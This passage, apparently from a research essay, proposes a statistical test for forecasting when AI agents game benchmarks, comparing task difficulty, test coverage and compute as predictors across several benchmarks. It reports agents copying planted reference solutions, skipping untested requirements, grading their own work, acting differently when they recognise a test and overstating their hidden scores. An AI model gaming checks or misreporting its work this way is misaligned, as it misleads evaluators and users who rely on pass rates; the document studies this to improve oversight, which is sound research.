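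The kind of task mattered much more. Agents gamed 30.5% of the tasks in which they carried out a whole research project and 2.9% of those in which they built a specific program. Forecasting the average rate for each kind of task would give an AUC of about 0.75. On one task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Control over its own evaluation gives an agent an opportunity to game that none of the three predictors measures, so a fair comparison has to keep that control the same across tasks or add it as a predictor.

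### A joint test

An experimenter could compare the predictors in five steps:

1. Run every agent several times on a clean version of every task, with thorough tests and no known shortcut. Do this at two token limits, and fit a Rasch model that treats each agent at each limit as a separate test taker. This gives θ and β from data nearly free of gaming.
2. Make a second version of each task. Plant the reference solution in the same place each time, and remove a random share of the tests.
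3. Run the same agents on the second versions. Record separately whether an agent copied the solution and whether it knowingly skipped an untested requirement.
4. Fit a model of gaming that includes all the predictors.
5. Refit the model with whole tasks left out, and then with whole agents left out. Score its forecasts for the runs it has not seen.

The model for step 4 could be

log-odds of gaming = αᵢ + k(βⱼ − θᵢ) + v(1 − Vⱼ) + m ln C.

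This adds Vⱼ, the coverage of task j, to the earlier models of propensity, the gap and compute. C is the token limit, and taking its logarithm means that every doubling of the limit has the same effect. C has to be the limit rather than the number of tokens the agent used, because gaming can shorten a run.

Removing tests at random matters because harder tasks often have tests that cover less, as in *SpecBench*. If difficulty and missing coverage had a correlation of 0.9, separating their effects would take about five times as many tasks as if they were uncorrelated. The planted solution also provides a check on the coverage result. Coverage should help predict when agents skip requirements but not when they copy the planted solution, since a copied solution passes any set of tests. If coverage predicted both equally well, it would probably be a proxy for something else, such as task length.

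The number of tasks limits the test more than the number of runs does. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* uses a similar regression, with a separate intercept for each agent and each problem. It has 360 runs in each condition but only nine problems with faulty checkers. Gaming rates on these problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% without intervention, and according to the paper, nine problems are too few to estimate this variation precisely. With nine tasks, one unusual task could determine whether difficulty or coverage looked like the better predictor.

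That study also dropped six models that gamed less than 8% of the time in a first screening. Dropping them makes sense for testing a remedy, but a test of forecasts should keep them, because a good forecast has to identify the agents that rarely game.

Step 5 leaves out whole tasks because each task has its own peculiarities. If some runs on a task stayed in the training data, the model could learn that task's gaming rate directly and make little use of its difficulty or coverage. Closely related tasks should be left out together for the same reason. Ge and colleagues used much the same approach when forecasting whether agents would pass, leaving out tasks, then agents, then whole benchmarks.

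### Scoring the forecasts

The baseline forecasts each agent's average gaming rate on the training tasks for all of its runs. On some benchmarks this is already hard to beat. With the rates in the table above, and assuming equal numbers of runs, it would have an AUC of 0.78 on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. On *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the published counts give 0.61 with the original prompts and 0.72 when the prompt warned of a possible vulnerability. The warning made four agents game less and Gemini game more, so knowing which agent was running became more informative. (All three figures are slightly flattering, because they score the averages on the runs that produced them.)

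A pooled AUC of 0.75 could therefore be much better than the baseline on one benchmark and no better on another. Calculating the AUC separately for each agent is more informative, because the baseline then always scores 0.5. *BAITBENCH* makes an even stricter comparison for a different predictor, the number of experiments an agent marked as worth keeping. Among runs with the same model, kind of task, dataset size and prompt, this number separated gamed runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.759. The matching rules out the agent's identity as an explanation, but the number can't be used as a forecast because it comes from the run itself.

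AUC ignores calibration, so the comparison also needs log loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 1.20 if the agent games the test and 0.36 if it doesn't. Log loss penalizes both poor ranking and poor calibration, and it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B both have θ = 1, but A's propensity is −3 and B's is −1. The fitted coefficients are k = 0.8, v = 2 and m = 0.3. Every run has a limit of 10,000 tokens, and C is measured in units of 10,000 tokens, so ln C = 0. On a task with a gap of 1 and coverage of 40%, A's log-odds of gaming are −3 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1, which is a probability of 27%. Each agent attempts four held-out tasks 20 times each.

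| Task | Gap | Coverage | Forecast for A | Runs A gamed | Forecast for B | Runs B gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 90% | 3% | 0 | 17% | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 12% | 3 | 50% | 9 |
| 3 | −1 | 40% | 7% | 1 | 35% | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 27% | 6 | 73% | 15 |

The forecasts add up to about 45 gamed runs, and the agents gamed 46, so overall calibration is good. The next table compares the full model with simpler ones. The baseline uses the average rates from the training tasks, 12% for A and 45% for B. The two middle rows set the missing predictor to its average value to keep the arithmetic short, but a real test would refit the model.

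| Forecast | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average rate | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Propensity and coverage | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Propensity and gap | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Propensity, gap and coverage | 0.81 | 0.46 |

In this example, the gap improves prediction slightly more than coverage does, and using both works better than using either alone. The improvement in pooled AUC looks modest because the baseline can already separate B's runs from A's. Within each agent's runs, the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.79 for A and 0.71 for B.

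With only four tasks, these differences could easily be luck. A real test should resample whole tasks and agents many times and check how often the ranking of the predictors changes. Resampling individual runs would make the results look too certain, since 20 runs on one task provide little evidence about other tasks.

Compute has no effect in the example because the token limit never changes. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens would add 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48, to the log-odds. If A's ability stayed the same, the forecast for A on the last task would rise from 27% to 37%.

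Leaving out a whole agent is a harder test. If a third agent had θ = 1 but there were no data on its gaming, the model would have to assume an average propensity, here −2. It would then forecast about 20 gamed runs in 80, but the true figure would be about 10 for an agent like A and 35 for one like B. It would still rank the tasks correctly by how likely the agent is to game them. For new agents, the gap and coverage may therefore be useful for choosing which runs to read, but not for correcting a pass rate until someone has audited some of the agent's own runs.

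### Data that could support the test

No existing dataset has everything the joint test needs.

| Data | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | 89 tasks with the same kind of planted shortcut | Different token limits, varied coverage and more than five agents |
| GSO | 102 tasks with public results and transcripts | Published gaming labels for each attempt and a measure of coverage |
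| *SpecBench* | 30 tasks with different amounts of coverage and search | Fitted difficulties and labels that separate gaming from bugs |
| Text games from Roth and colleagues | Five set levels of difficulty, with ten runs per agent at each | Runs without shortcuts and any measure of coverage |
| Collection from Krsteski and Meyer | 5,230 tasks and 497 agents | Gaming labels |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* comes closest to providing the data needed for this test. With the prompt that forbade reading the planted folder, only 18 of 437 finished runs touched the files, so those runs could be used to estimate θ and β with little gaming from the planted shortcut. With the original prompts, agents gamed 158 of 438 runs, which is enough to look for a pattern.

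The difficulty estimates would be crude, however. With one attempt from each of five agents, a task can have zero to five passes, so a Rasch model would sort the 89 tasks into at most six levels. Tasks that all five agents passed, or that none passed, would have no finite difficulty estimate. Results from other agents on the same tasks could help, but they often include few attempts. Krsteski and Meyer's collection averages 1.2 attempts for each pair of agent and task.

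Researchers could use these data to test the gap against the baseline but not against coverage, because the planted solution passes the tests whatever they check. They also couldn't test compute properly, since each agent ran with its default settings. GSO has a similar limit, but researchers could label its released transcripts without running any agents.

Zhao and colleagues varied both coverage and the number of search steps, so *SpecBench* is the best source for comparing those two predictors. But its measure of gaming also counts unintentional bugs, which the gap and coverage may also predict, so someone would have to relabel the programs to separate gaming from bugs.

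*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also has visible and hidden scores, and it adds another possible predictor, the model's own forecast. After each run, the model read the log of its work and predicted its hidden score. Every model was too optimistic on average, by 13 to 40 points. Where the hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score. Models that overestimate their work this much would also misjudge how much of a pass rate is genuine, though their forecasts might still rank runs well.

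Collecting new data may be cheaper than repairing old data. The 2,225 runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price, it would cost about $8,000 to have ten agents attempt both versions of 89 tasks twice at each of two token limits. Preparing the second versions and checking for skipped requirements would probably cost more than the runs.

### Forecasts outside the test setting

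A forecast can pass every step of the joint test and still fail on a different benchmark. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the models rank in the same order by gaming rate on all four kinds of task, apart from ties. Someone who held out one kind of task would conclude that propensity carries over very well. But the ranking of the same agents differed across *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*, so the joint test should also hold out a whole benchmark.

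A small change to the prompt can move agents' gaming rates in opposite directions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a warning about a possible vulnerability cut Kimi K3's gaming rate from 22.7% to 11.8% and raised Gemini's from 47.7% to 59.8%. The tasks, tests and agents were the same, so the difficulty gap and coverage can't explain either change. A forecaster would have to re-estimate each agent's propensity for the new prompt.

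Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test. One model in Gui's study reasoned that benchmarks copy a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, and suspected the fix might still be in the stored data. An agent that thinks this way might game more on benchmarks than in ordinary work, where the fix usually doesn't exist yet. But if an agent expects evaluators to inspect its work, it might game less on benchmarks.

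If moving to ordinary use changed an agent's propensity by the same amount on every task, the ranking would stay the same. For example, lowering the log-odds by 1 would turn forecasts of 27% and 12% into 12% and 5%. But if the agent gamed only on tasks that looked like benchmarks, the ranking would be wrong too. Much ordinary work also has no fixed tests, so there may be no coverage to measure.

A company that uses an agent could check the forecasts by auditing a random sample of its real runs. If the forecasts for 200 runs averaged a 10% chance of gaming, the auditors should find about 20 gamed runs. Finding only eight would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, provided the auditors could recognize gaming. That may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make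 monitoring possible are weakening.
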